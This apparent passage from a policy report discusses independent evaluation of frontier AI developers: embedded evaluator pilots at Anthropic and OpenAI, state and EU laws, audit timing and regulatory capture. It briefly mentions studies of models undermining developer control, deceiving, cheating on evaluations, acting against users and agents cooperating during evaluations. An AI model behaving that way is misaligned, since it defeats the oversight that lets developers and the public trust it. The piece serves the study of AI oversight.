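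Anthropic began first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would give a team from METR employee-like access. METR will publish its results. The six-member team uses company equipment, and Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

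OpenAI's pilot is more limited. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praised the choice of assessors but agreed that the pilot fell short of the pledge.

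EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. OpenAI had agreed beforehand that Apollo could publicly explain the limits of its work. If Apollo had not had that right, readers might have taken an inconclusive result as reassuring. Every assessor should have the same right, since it does very little harm to an honest developer.

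Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from a developer's safety claims and try to verify or disprove each one. This would produce a list of claims checked before anything went wrong, which is the evidence a study of readiness claims needs. The approach would still miss dangers the developer had made no claim about, such as agents cooperating during an evaluation.

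### The laws

Lawmakers have so far relied mainly on disclosure, although Illinois has gone further.

| Measure | Outside assessment | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers describe how they use third parties, but need not undergo an audit | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar approach to California's | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |
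| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers hire a third party for a yearly compliance audit | Passed in 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Signatories have qualified independent evaluators test their models | Voluntary, but the EU has been able to enforce the underlying AI Act against developers since August 2026 |
| Amodei's plan | Compulsory outside testing and evaluators inside companies | A proposal |

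SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report the most serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea behind the law as one in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies can verify what they say. The law's reporting rules did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, and Singer and colleagues say that California will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

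Illinois has the strongest state provision on outside assessment, requiring a developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". It still has two weaknesses that earlier research would predict. Under this wording, the developer hires its own auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment, and the audit covers compliance rather than the quality of the safeguards.

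A yearly audit is also slow for this industry. About six and a half weeks passed between the sighting of the message board in late May and the attack on Hugging Face's servers. A yearly audit on a random day would have had a one in eight chance of falling within that period, and a quarterly audit an even chance. Only continuous assessment would have been sure to overlap with it.

The European code calls for independent evaluations of models. These could reveal that a model is good at hacking or tends to cheat. They would be less likely to reveal that a company's staff had let a suspicious evaluation continue, because that depends on the organisation rather than the model.

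Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) sets out a more demanding plan. The most advanced developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The waiting period would give assessors time to examine a model before the company came to depend on it. Even full access would not give them that time if development moved faster than they could work.

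### Expertise and regulatory capture

Singer and colleagues give a good reason to let developers design safeguards, which is that developers hold much of the technical knowledge. A government that writes detailed rules too early may lock in bad ones, and if it waits too long, people may get hurt. Disclosure lets the government learn before it decides. The investigation at OpenAI supports part of this argument, because the outsiders relied on the company's researchers to explain the data and still made mistakes.

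But OpenAI's staff had the expertise to diagnose the alert correctly on 27 June and still let the evaluation run. There is therefore a much stronger case for trusting developers to design safeguards than for trusting them to judge whether those safeguards are good enough, especially when finding them inadequate would delay a product.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of its own regulation and uses it for its own benefit, for example by supporting rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. The concern is reasonable, because a rule that only three or four companies could satisfy would protect them from competition, even if nobody intended that. The cost to small businesses was one reason the Pentagon halted its contractor inspections.

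Lawmakers can limit this danger by applying these duties only to large developers, as California and Illinois do. Amodei's plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training, which suggests that the company isn't only seeking an advantage. This evidence is not conclusive, since a market leader might accept a constraint that hurts its rivals more.

Companies can also capture assessors and officials by hiring them. One writer of *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for California's Office of Emergency Services. The field has few experts, and these moves don't show that anyone's judgement was biased. Still, an assessor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to go easy on it, even if the developer pays nothing for the assessment. Brundage and colleagues want a compulsory waiting period for people who move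 between companies and auditors in either direction, and OpenAI lists "cool off periods" among the protocols for its pilot.
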